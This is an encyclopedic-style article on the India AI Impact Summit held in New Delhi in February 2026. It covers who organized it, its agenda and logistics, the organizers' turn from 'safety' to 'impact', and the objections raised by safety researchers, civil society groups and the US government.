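# The Organizers of the India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi 2026

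## Who convened the summit and how it was run

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organized it through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI program, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted it. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attended, along with many students and other members of the public. The summit produced a non-binding statement, the New Delhi Declaration.

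The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that changes its host and name each time. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to get governments talking about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 kept that subject, added innovation and inclusion, and drew voluntary safety commitments from companies. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France turned to public-interest uses, jobs and investment. India focused on the practical effects of AI, above all in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. No earlier summit had taken place there. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028. The Indian organizers want to use the Geneva summit to carry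 their own commitments forward.

India became the host of the fourth summit after Modi offered to hold it during the third, in Paris, which he co-chaired with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. India already had some standing in this kind of diplomacy, having chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, in 2023. Hosting matters more than it would in an established institution because the series has no permanent secretariat, so the host government chooses the themes and format and leads the drafting of any resulting text. In 2026, a handful of offices in New Delhi did this work.

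### The offices behind it

Modi received the visiting leaders and opened the exhibition on 16 February and the summit proper on 19 February, when Macron and the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, also spoke. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, had political responsibility for the summit under Modi. He chaired the ministry's press conference in the days before the summit, according to *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response* (2026), a notice on the website of Digital India, a MeitY program. He also announced the results to the press at the end, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). Jitin Prasada, his junior minister, sat beside him both times.

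Vaishnaw holds three portfolios at once, which helps to explain his prominence. IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) lists them as railways, information and broadcasting, and electronics and IT. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, is part of the information and broadcasting ministry. Vaishnaw was therefore responsible for both the summit and the office that published the official account of it. The bureau's head was on the platform at the closing press conference.

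S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, chaired an earlier briefing on the summit's themes and progress. *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, from the ministry's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), names ten other officials for the briefing, all from the ministry or agencies under it.

Abhishek Singh was the official closest to the work. He was then additional secretary in MeitY, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, and director general of the National Informatics Centre, which builds and runs the government's computer systems. Singh had spent much of his career putting public services online. A profile by WSA, an international award scheme for digital projects, lists him as a former head of NeGD, the Digital India Corporation and MyGov, the government's platform for citizens. Under the Mission's computing scheme, private firms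 buy the specialized chips that AI needs and the state subsidizes the people who use them. In an interview the month after the summit, Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, Singh put the total at almost 40,000 chips and said many visiting countries had shown interest in the model.

The Ministry of External Affairs had a smaller but necessary role. It published the declaration, and its spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, joined Vaishnaw at the closing press conference. Its officials also took part in the preparations, at least on paper. Amit Shukla, a joint secretary at the ministry, was listed as the second speaker for a working group's meeting in December 2025, when MeitY had not yet confirmed its own main speaker.

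### Sutras, Chakras and working groups

The organizers used Sanskrit terms for the agenda. Three Sutras (threads, or short guiding texts) set out the principles. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an explainer from the week before the summit, defines "People" as AI that protects rights and widens access to services, "Planet" as energy-efficient systems and uses that help with the climate, and "Progress" as productivity and growth that more countries share in. The organizers turned these principles into seven subjects for discussion, called Chakras (wheels), each with its own international working group.

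| Chakra | What the working group was to pursue |
| --- | --- |
| Human Capital | Training, and a fair transition for workers |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Systems designed from the start for diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | Faster research and wider scientific collaboration |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
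| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to computing power, data and infrastructure |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Productivity and inclusive development |

Safety was the whole subject of the summit at Bletchley Park, but it was one of seven themes in New Delhi. The Press Information Bureau listed India's efforts under that theme, Safe and Trusted AI. They included 13 projects to build tools for tasks such as reducing bias, and a national AI Safety Institute that the government was still setting up. The bureau also listed Mission Digital ShramSetu, a proposal to make AI affordable for informal workers, which has little to do with whether a system is safe.

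By the bureau's count, more than 100 countries took part in the working groups, which Indian and foreign co-chairs led together. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the group on Safe and Trusted AI, and Yoichi Iida was the co-chair from Japan. The agenda of a one-day meeting that the group called in Chennai on 11 December 2025 shows how it worked. The host institution published the agenda as *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. The two subjects were whether countries, particularly in the Global South, needed a shared repository of datasets, benchmarks, tools and governance protocols for AI safety, and how governments with few specialists could put general principles of AI governance into practice.

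Each subject got a public panel and a closed roundtable of about 20 people. The provisional list of panelists included companies (Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys, Wipro), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. It also included Indian policy researchers such as Jhalak Kakkar of National Law University Delhi. Of the subjects, the repository progressed furthest, from a working group's seminar to the New Delhi Declaration, which recognized a similar collection under the name Trusted AI Commons.

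India also had a good deal of influence over what the groups took up, even though they had foreign co-chairs. In the Swissnex interview, Singh describes a proposal from the group on Democratizing AI Resources for a shared computing platform for the Global South, similar to the one the IndiaAI Mission had built in India.

Singh dated the start of preparations to July 2025, although a notice of public consultation on the summit was circulating by mid-June. Between then and February, he said, the organizers held around 600 preliminary events, about 500 of them in India and more than 100 abroad, and he credited this consultation with giving other countries a sense of ownership. That is between two and three events a day for more than seven months, which one ministry could hardly have run by itself. Many were probably like the meeting in Chennai, which a university organized under the summit's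 name, and were a form of consultation rather than negotiation.

### The week at Bharat Mandapam

The summit consisted of several events at Bharat Mandapam, a convention center in New Delhi. The India AI Impact Expo opened on 16 February with more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and a research symposium followed on 18 February. At the leaders' plenary on 19 February, heads of government, ministers and representatives of international institutions set out their priorities. That evening, company executives and government leaders discussed investment, research and the deployment of AI systems at a CEO roundtable. Technology executives at the summit included Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

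Accounts of the summit give different dates for it. The official program ran for five days, from 16 to 20 February. The government kept the exhibition open for a sixth day, the 21st, with longer evening hours, and Singh included that day when he gave the summit's dates as 16 to 21 February. The New Delhi Declaration is dated 18 and 19 February.

Turnout among senior guests matched what the organizers had promised. The Press Information Bureau had forecast 15 to 20 heads of government, over 50 ministers and more than 40 chief executives. More than 20 national leaders and about 60 ministers came, with delegations from over 100 countries. Total attendance is much less certain. Singh, one of the organizers, told Swissnex that the summit brought together more than 500,000 participants in over 500 sessions, but he did not explain how they were counted. Since the venue was closed to the public on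 19 February, the total implies about 100,000 people on each of the five open days if everybody came once. If the figure counts entries and many people came back, the number of individuals was much lower. The crowds were certainly large, though, because the government gave the public response as its reason for adding a day.

The IndiaAI Mission and Intel India ran a campaign asking people to pledge to use AI responsibly. It had a target of 5,000 pledges and collected 250,946 valid ones in 24 hours, a Guinness World Record.

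On 17 February, the day after Modi opened the exhibition, Bloomberg News reported that a security lockdown ahead of a prime ministerial visit had left delegates stranded without food or water. Dhananjay Yadav, an entrepreneur from Bengaluru, wrote that his company had paid for flights, rooms and a booth, and that its wearable devices then disappeared inside a high-security zone. The Delhi police later recovered them. The closure on 19 February annoyed people who had registered for that day, and the extension to 21 February in effect replaced the lost day. MeitY does not run the prime minister's security, but it planned a mass public exhibition and a series of visits by heads of government at the same venue in the same week, and that choice led to much of the trouble.

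In the best-known embarrassment, a representative of Galgotias University, a private university with a stand at the exhibition, presented a robot dog as the university's own development. Social media users recognized it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree Robotics sells. Krishnan said the government did not want exhibitors to show items that were not their own, and the organizers told the university to vacate its stall. The university apologized and called its representative "ill-informed". The Times of India then reported a second case from the same university, involving a soccer drone from Korea.

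The organizers acted quickly once the story was out, but they had helped spread the claim about the robot. Vaishnaw had shared a video of it on social media, and the post later disappeared. Evidently nobody had checked the claim before the exhibition opened or the minister posted the video. The Indian National Congress, the main opposition party, used the affair against the government. On 20 February, members of its youth wing protested inside the venue against Modi and a recent trade deal with the United States. A court sent four of them to police custody, and the Delhi high court granted the protesters bail on 2 March.

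### Where the organizers are now

Singh was the first to leave. An order of 31 March 2026 moved him to the Ministry of Education as director general of the National Testing Agency, which runs India's national entrance examinations. Business Today (2026) described the transfer as part of a bureaucratic reshuffle and noted that it came a month after the summit, which had drawn criticism over logistics and security. The only evidence that the move was a punishment is its timing. Officers of the Indian Administrative Service, to which Singh belongs, routinely move between unrelated departments, and leading the testing agency is a prominent post. He still held the post in September, when Hindustan Times' *NEET to move to computer-based test ‘very soon’, says NTA DG* (2026) quoted him on plans for the medical entrance examination.

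A more practical worry is the transfer's effect on the follow-up. Singh said in the Swissnex interview that he hoped to have a framework for shared global computing ready by the Geneva summit, with money and help from bodies such as the World Bank. He had left his post by the time the interview appeared, and its headline called him an "Ex Additional Secretary". The top post at the IndiaAI Mission then stood empty for two months. Early in June the government gave it to Saurabh Vijay as an additional charge, according to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). Vijay already had a full-time job running the Unique Identification Authority of India, the agency behind the country's biometric identity system.

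Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) confirms Vijay's arrival and reports that Sudeep Shrivastava became the Mission's chief operating officer at the same time. Shrivastava, a joint secretary in MeitY, provides some continuity below the CEO, as he was one of the officials at Krishnan's briefing before the summit.

Krishnan remains secretary of MeitY. IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) gave him that title on 4 December, when it reported a speech in which he urged Indian firms to develop their own robotics products. Vaishnaw is also still in office. He was IT minister on 6 November, when Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026) reported his aim of making India the world's capital of AI applications. The ministerial posts, including Prasada's, could change soon. On 19 November the Hindi newspaper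 Patrika (2026) reported renewed speculation about a cabinet reshuffle around the turn of the year. Vaishnaw's ministry is late with a consultation paper. On 8 October he promised it within a month, but it had not come out by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

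## Why the organizers chose "impact"

S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, explained the summit's name in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, ten weeks before the event (transcript published as *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). He said the organizers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" and toward what AI could do for human development. He traced the choice to Modi, who had repeatedly told officials to approach AI with a positive outlook and without fear.

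The word "impact" was broad enough to cover several different aims. In PMINDIA's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*, an interview with the news agency ANI on the prime minister's website, Modi contrasted it with innovation for its own sake. He wanted AI to bring fair results and did not want early adopters to hoard the benefits. Singh objected to restrictive regulation. In Oxford Policy Pod's *From Safety to Impact* (2025), a student podcast, he argued for global rules that put responsible use ahead of limits on development.

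### The argument from access

At his briefing on the summit's themes, Krishnan began with who controls AI. He said that governments around the world feared it would end up in a few places and under the control of a small set of companies, according to the ministry's press release as carried by the news site The Samikhsya. AI use is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research that governments first commissioned at Bletchley Park, found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

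Few of those countries will train a frontier model soon, so the organizers asked what they would need to use AI well. Krishnan said they would need computing power, models and data so that local developers could adapt systems to a particular country or community. Without these, a government can only buy what foreign companies offer, and Singh warned on the Oxford podcast against depending solely on Western models. In South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), he said that subsidized computing, open-source models and curated datasets could help nations "become creators of AI, not just consumers".

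If access matters because of what people do with it, use is the natural measure of a summit. The Press Information Bureau (2025) had already promised a discussion of "measurable impact" the previous October. Krishnan gave CSIS everyday examples, such as diagnostic tools that could help a country with too few doctors and teaching tools that could improve its schools. His most specific example was credit. A street vendor who wants a small loan has no financial history, and checking the application costs a bank too much for the sum involved. But India's digital payment system, UPI, records the vendor's sales. AI could use that record to estimate the vendor's cash flow and the risk of lending, which would make small loans cheaper to provide.

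Modi told ANI that health centers were already using AI to detect tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease early, and that the dairy cooperative Amul was using it to advise 3.6 million women farmers in Gujarati. In a February interview with the trade magazine Voice&Data, Singh said he would consider the whole IndiaAI Mission a success if a large share of the roughly 500 million Indians who make no real use of online services started using them by speaking their own language. These people often don't use such services because they would have to read English or type. Singh wanted no more pilot projects because, in his experience, they tend not to expand.

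Such a test is useful because it is possible to fail it. But it measures a decade of Indian policy, and a meeting of a few days can contribute only a little to the result. When CSIS asked what would make the summit more than talk, Krishnan set shorter-term goals, including an agreed agenda, a display of useful applications and a demonstration of how India shares computing power.

Krishnan also explained why AI looks more like an opportunity in India than in the West. Earlier waves of automation replaced manual labor, while AI threatens office work, which makes up a smaller share of Indian jobs. His interviewer cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 19% of Indians, were more concerned than excited about AI. India's large IT services industry is an exception. In an interview with The Hindu (LexisNexis, *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance*, 2026), Krishnan conceded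 that some routine programming jobs would disappear, though he expected AI to create many more.

Modi told ANI that climate applications, farm productivity, public health and access in many languages were central issues for India, and he presented the summit as a platform for voices that earlier summits had underrepresented. Ravindran, who chaired the working group on Safe and Trusted AI, defended the change of subject on similar grounds. In Nidhi Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right*, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, he said that an exclusive focus on safety might have been counterproductive in countries that could use AI to improve basic health care and education. He thought that opening with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" was the wrong way to frame the conversation.

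Ravindran's argument depends on that number, but he gave no source for it. A health ministry can reasonably attend to other things first if the chance that AI destroys humanity is one in a million, but if it is several percent, the Global South has as much to lose as anyone. The rest of the organizers' case does not depend on the risk being so small. Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, concluded that the summit had made wider use and development "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation on AI, which need not wait for answers on safety.

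### Modi's address of 19 February

At the opening ceremony, Modi said the summit's "core purpose" was to make AI human-centered and responsible, according to the official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He compared AI to nuclear power, which has proved both destructive and beneficial, and to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver.

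He then presented a framework called MANAV, after a word for "human", in which each letter stands for a principle. The same day, the government matched these principles to its policies in the Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi's Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026).

| Principle | Modi's explanation | Policies the government listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral and ethical systems | AI needs ethical guidelines | AI literacy in schools; the mass pledge campaign |
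| Accountable governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | The IndiaAI Mission; national AI governance guidelines |
| National sovereignty | Data belongs to those who generate it | Domestic chips, computing power and models |
| Accessible and inclusive | AI should be a multiplier, not a monopoly | Shared computing, datasets and models |
| Valid and legitimate | AI must be lawful and verifiable | Rules on synthetic content; tools to reduce bias and audit algorithms |

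Almost all of these policies predate the speech, so MANAV is mainly a new label for what India was already doing. Modi explained sovereignty as a matter of who owns data, but the government's Press Information Bureau extended it to a domestic chip industry. The bureau also described the fifth principle as "Trust, Safety, and Legality", although Modi had not mentioned safety when he explained it.

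He did raise particular dangers elsewhere in the address. He said deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio and video) were destabilizing open societies, and called for labels and watermarks on AI-generated content. He also called for AI that is safe for children. He argued for open code as well. Some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, he said, but when code is open, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". Outsiders can find flaws in an open model, but they can also remove its safeguards, a risk Modi did not mention.

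The most quoted part of the speech divided people into those who see only fear in AI and those who see fortune. "India does not see fear in AI," Modi said. "India sees fortune in AI." The division is crude, and his own comparison with nuclear power does not fit it.

### What the organizers said about risk

Singh was the most dismissive of the old agenda. The week before the summit, he told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, 2026). He accepted that the risks were real and gave Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example, but said that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". That is weak evidence against the fears raised at Bletchley Park, which were largely about systems more capable than those of 2023. Singh also insisted that the safety of frontier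 models remained "on the table".

On 20 February, at the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, Singh granted that Bengio and colleagues had identified the risks of frontier models, but said that this was "not sufficient" without tools to measure and address them. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has the transcript. Developers test most models mainly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the same event of why this matters. When a pregnant woman in Malawi reports that her waters have broken, the local phrase literally means that she has thrown away water, and a health chatbot that worked from the English could miss an emergency.

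Modi went further than his officials on international rules. He told ANI that the world needed a "global compact on AI" with human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, and he pointed to the global norms for aviation and shipping. PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarizes his second speech on 19 February, in which he asked AI companies to make their safety rules visible and verifiable, a "glass box" rather than a black box. Although the organizers had chosen not to lead with existential risk, he also cited a thought experiment from the literature on that subject, the paper clip problem, in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it.

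Vaishnaw came closest to the concerns of Bletchley Park in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. He singled out three practical approaches from the report: model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model reaches a given capability. He called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. He added that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data was also essential.

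Institutional readiness connects this foreword to a summit about impact. A threshold protects people only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, and many developing countries lack the specialists and computers to do so. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the launch of the research network that researchers in such countries cannot evaluate models without computing power, so on this view wider access to computing is a safety measure.

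The reasoning works well for failures that local testing can catch, like the mistranslated symptom. It helps less with dangers that arise inside an American or Chinese laboratory, because a country that can test a model may be unable to stop its release. Vaishnaw did not say who should act if a model crossed a threshold. He also wanted the gaps in risk management closed "alongside innovation", although immature frameworks could equally be a reason to slow down.

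Britain's tone had changed too. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote a foreword to the same report about trust, adoption and prosperity, and did not use the word "risk". Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the report to dangers at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. Bias was one of the risks Modi stressed to ANI. By early 2026, the Indian government was using "safety" in a partly different sense from the report.

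Krishnan's relaxed view rested partly on his forecast, given to The Hindu, that AI agents taking over work was "still far off". He also said that small, specialized tools were more useful and that the government was ready to regulate when necessary. His forecast now looks wrong, because by the end of the year agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Diplomatic and commercial aims

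The organizers openly sought a leading role for India. In April 2025, Krishnan said that India wanted "a leadership position on behalf of the global south" in spreading AI, according to The Tribune's *Besides domestic deployment, India wants to see AI usage in Global South*. But he told The Hindu that India might lead in affordable technology and deployment, and "not necessarily in AI governance or regulation".

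The organizers were just as explicit about their commercial aims. Singh gave Voice&Data three objectives for the summit: to make India the place where the world buys AI talent and services, to persuade investors to fund Indian startups so that founders stay, and to offer the Global South a model of shared access. The Press Information Bureau, in its official paper *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), likewise expected the event to help make India a "global hub" for AI. Modi told ANI that he wanted India among the top three AI powers, as a creator of the technology as well as a user, and he ended his address with an invitation to "Design and Develop in India".

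Investment and domestic capacity go together in this plan. In Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, Krishnan explained that the state subsidizes users of computing power, which guarantees a market for private investors. Vaishnaw told reporters in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that by the summit India had nearly four times the 10,000 chips it had first aimed for. He valued the investors' pledges above all as a sign of the world's confidence in India's role, and reported strong support for a "sovereign bouquet" of Indian models.

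Observers saw a larger strategy. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of large technology companies, read the summit as a continuation of the pursuit of economic and diplomatic leadership that India had advanced through its G20 presidency in 2023. This is close to what the organizers said themselves, but the institute went further, describing India as seeking a new form of "technological non-alignment" between the great powers. Manish Chand, an Indian foreign affairs editor, made a similar inference in *South by South focus on people centric solutions at India AI summit*, writing that India's larger goal was to promote a "third way" between American corporate dominance and Chinese state control.

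Krishnan came closest to this when he told CSIS that countries should not depend too much on any one region for their technology. But the AI Now Institute pointed out that India still relies on large technology companies for critical infrastructure. Singh acknowledged part of this problem to Swissnex after the summit. One American company, Nvidia, controls much of the market for the chips that India's shared computing depends on.

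## Objections to the change of emphasis, and the replies

Critics of the New Delhi summit wanted different things. Some AI safety researchers wanted the series to return to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. Many rights groups had found that agenda too narrow from the start, and complained that business dominated the New Delhi summit. The US government welcomed the change of emphasis but objected to the idea of international rules.

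### Keeping the series on frontier AI

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest case for a narrow agenda in January 2025, a year before the New Delhi summit. It pointed out that the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations already discussed AI in general, but no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. The early summits had brought governments together with the few companies that build frontier models, and the regular dates kept up the pressure. At Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise to present their plans for managing risk at the Paris summit. The paper's co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and researchers from Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes.

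They also argued that a wider agenda could weaken the series. Once a summit takes up misinformation or the future of work, it concerns a much larger group of technology companies, and the talks can get drawn into older disputes such as how to regulate social media. They contrasted this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which they thought had succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They still wanted hosts to keep development on the agenda in some form. They proposed two tracks, one in which the leading AI countries and companies would deal with advanced AI, and another in which many more countries would discuss AI in the public interest, with the host setting the agenda.

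Lucia Velasco put the case for a smaller group more bluntly to Transformer the week before the summit, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. Nicolas Miailhe, another co-author, worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley" and said that a good consultant who saw the seven Chakras would advise the organizers to push one or two.

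In a July 2026 follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that participation had grown at the summit. They still argued for two tracks, so that public engagement would not displace "sustained work on frontier AI governance". Bengio signed again, and Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, joined as a co-author. Fathom, an American nonprofit whose staff attended the summit, reached a similar verdict in *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, writing that the summit had "traded governance ambition for broad-based access and widespread optimism".

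Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more concerned about the lack of binding rules than about the breadth of the agenda. During the summit he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He was milder after the results came out, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urging countries to build binding law on them (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*).

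Ravindran, the chair of the Safe and Trusted AI working group, has given the most direct reply. In their June podcast, he and Singh rejected the idea that India had left safety behind, and Ravindran blamed the press for that impression. He thought existential risk was the wrong place to start in the Global South. He also cited the summit itself, estimating that more than 60% of the events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters.

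That figure is weak evidence, because sessions on cheap computing power and research partnerships would count toward it. Ravindran's reason for including them was that they all help to make AI development safe. But by that standard nearly everything on the wider agenda would count as safety, so the agenda could never dilute the discussion of safety.

The group's products are better evidence, and Ravindran was frank about their limits. The Trusted AI Commons did not receive enough money to develop anything itself, so for now it will collect other people's tools and tests. The group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance that lists issues a national policy should cover. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, and Ravindran said almost none of them would have supported a more prescriptive text. Both products could help governments deploying AI, but neither includes requests or requirements for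 companies training frontier models. The group had no companies as members, so it could not replace the meetings between governments and developers that Velasco and her co-authors wanted to preserve. Companies made separate promises, which the organizers kept "lightweight", in Ravindran's word, but two firms still declined to sign.

Ravindran's argument about what safety should include is stronger. He counts it as a safety problem if AI takes over jobs it is not ready to do alone, and governments need data on how people use AI to detect this. Some people in the safety field accept that it had neglected such concerns. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Transformer that the field's failure to bring in the Global South was "a flaw". Frontier risk also remained on the program. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers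 a session on the subject in which participants discussed a "cut-throat race" between laboratories and the need to slow down. But this was one session among hundreds, and the leaders did not have to respond to it.

Ravindran also made a concession in the podcast that supports the objectors. By June, AI models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. He said that people had not expected this, and that India had to rely on foreign models to defend itself because its own developers had concentrated on other uses. A forum on frontier AI would be meant to give countries like India earlier warning of such a change.

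A more modest defense of the broad summit is that it kept the series alive. An expert on international governance told Transformer that if something bad happened around 2029 and governments needed to act together, they would be grateful to have a forum already in place.

### Business and civil society

Many civil society critics did not want to return to the Bletchley Park agenda. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) criticized the earlier company commitments in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a paper for the AI Now Institute. They wrote that the commitments covered a narrow range of future risks and contained much less about labor, competition and children's safety online. They doubted that the New Delhi summit would do better, because its focus on access would benefit the same companies. Their example was UPI, the Indian payment system that S. Krishnan had cited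 as a basis for cheaper loans. UPI is an open system built with state backing, but Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe dominate it.

The most detailed criticism of the program came from Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), published on the eve of the summit, reported on an analysis of the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organize about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Executives had a CEO Roundtable, but labor leaders and human rights defenders had no meeting of similar prestige. Gupta argued that this gave companies equal standing with governments and let them negotiate any future rules directly with states. He also objected to the Sanskrit names, which he linked to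 Hindu majoritarian politics.

*India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) described both the Paris and New Delhi summits as trade events meant to attract private investment. The Indian organizers had announced this commercial aim themselves. Sinha's more serious objection is that it displaced a better aim, which was to bring middle powers together to pool resources and depend less on American and Chinese companies. Instead, "democratization" came to mean more data and computing power for domestic firms, with very light regulation.

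Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, complained that the organizers did not permit civil society to attend on 19 February, when Modi and other leaders spoke. The venue was closed to the whole public that day, so the organizers had not singled these groups out, but the critics objected that chief executives were inside with the heads of government.

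Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, raised the same problem on a panel at the summit. She also noted that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Her panel was the only all-women one, and it took place in a remote room during the last session of the last day.

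The organizers nevertheless offered civil society much more than some of the criticism suggests. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) called strong engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Yet IT for Change, an Indian nonprofit that criticized the summit, joined consultations held by the chairs of three working groups (Human Capital; Democratizing AI Resources; and Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency). It also ran several of its own events during the week, including one with the Australian government.

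Hickok and colleagues mention expert engagement groups, accredited preliminary events and civil society sessions on the main program, and their conference in New Delhi drew more than 400 people. Entry was open to the public on the other days. By comparison, Alanoca and Okolo put attendance at about 100 for Bletchley Park and a little over 1,000 for Paris. If Ravindran's working group had no companies as members, companies did not have equal standing with governments in that group.

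Being consulted is different from having influence, though. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of civil society's inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and they found little connection between the civil society discussions and the decisions. This seems a fairer complaint than Amnesty's. The best evidence against it would be a passage in one of the summit's texts that a union or rights group had changed, but neither Hickok and colleagues nor IT for Change points to one.

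Few of these critics objected to the word "impact". In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, written after the summit, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) judged that the organizers had preferred spectacle to results, but thought campaigners could use the vocabulary. They wrote that talk of superintelligence centers on the concerns of billionaires, while "impact" at least centers on people's needs, "though weakly". Similarly, in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change told Kalia that the summit was market-first and short of diverse voices, but had opened some space for a vision of AI led by the Global South.

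### The American rejection of global governance

Secondary sources conflict over who delivered the American message. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the divergence of national AI systems, attributes the rejection of global governance to David Sacks. The same passage wrongly places the summit under India's G20 presidency, which ended in 2023. The White House published the speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the delegation, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The release names three other senior members, but not Sacks. The AFP report in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) confirms that Kratsios spoke on Friday, 20 February.

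"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said. He argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He called the move from "safety" to "impact" a positive development, but doubted it was much more than cosmetic, because too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did support rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children and workers, among others.

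Much of this resembles what the Indian organizers said about opportunity and fear. The two governments differ over international rules, since Modi wanted a global compact on AI. Kratsios also dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", although India had built its agenda around People, Planet and Progress.

Kratsios and India also mean different things by sovereignty. India wants its own models and chips. Kratsios considers a country sovereign if it owns and controls the best technology available, which he expected to be largely American, while its own companies catch up. He announced programs to help countries buy that technology, including new finance and a Tech Prosperity Corps of skilled volunteers.

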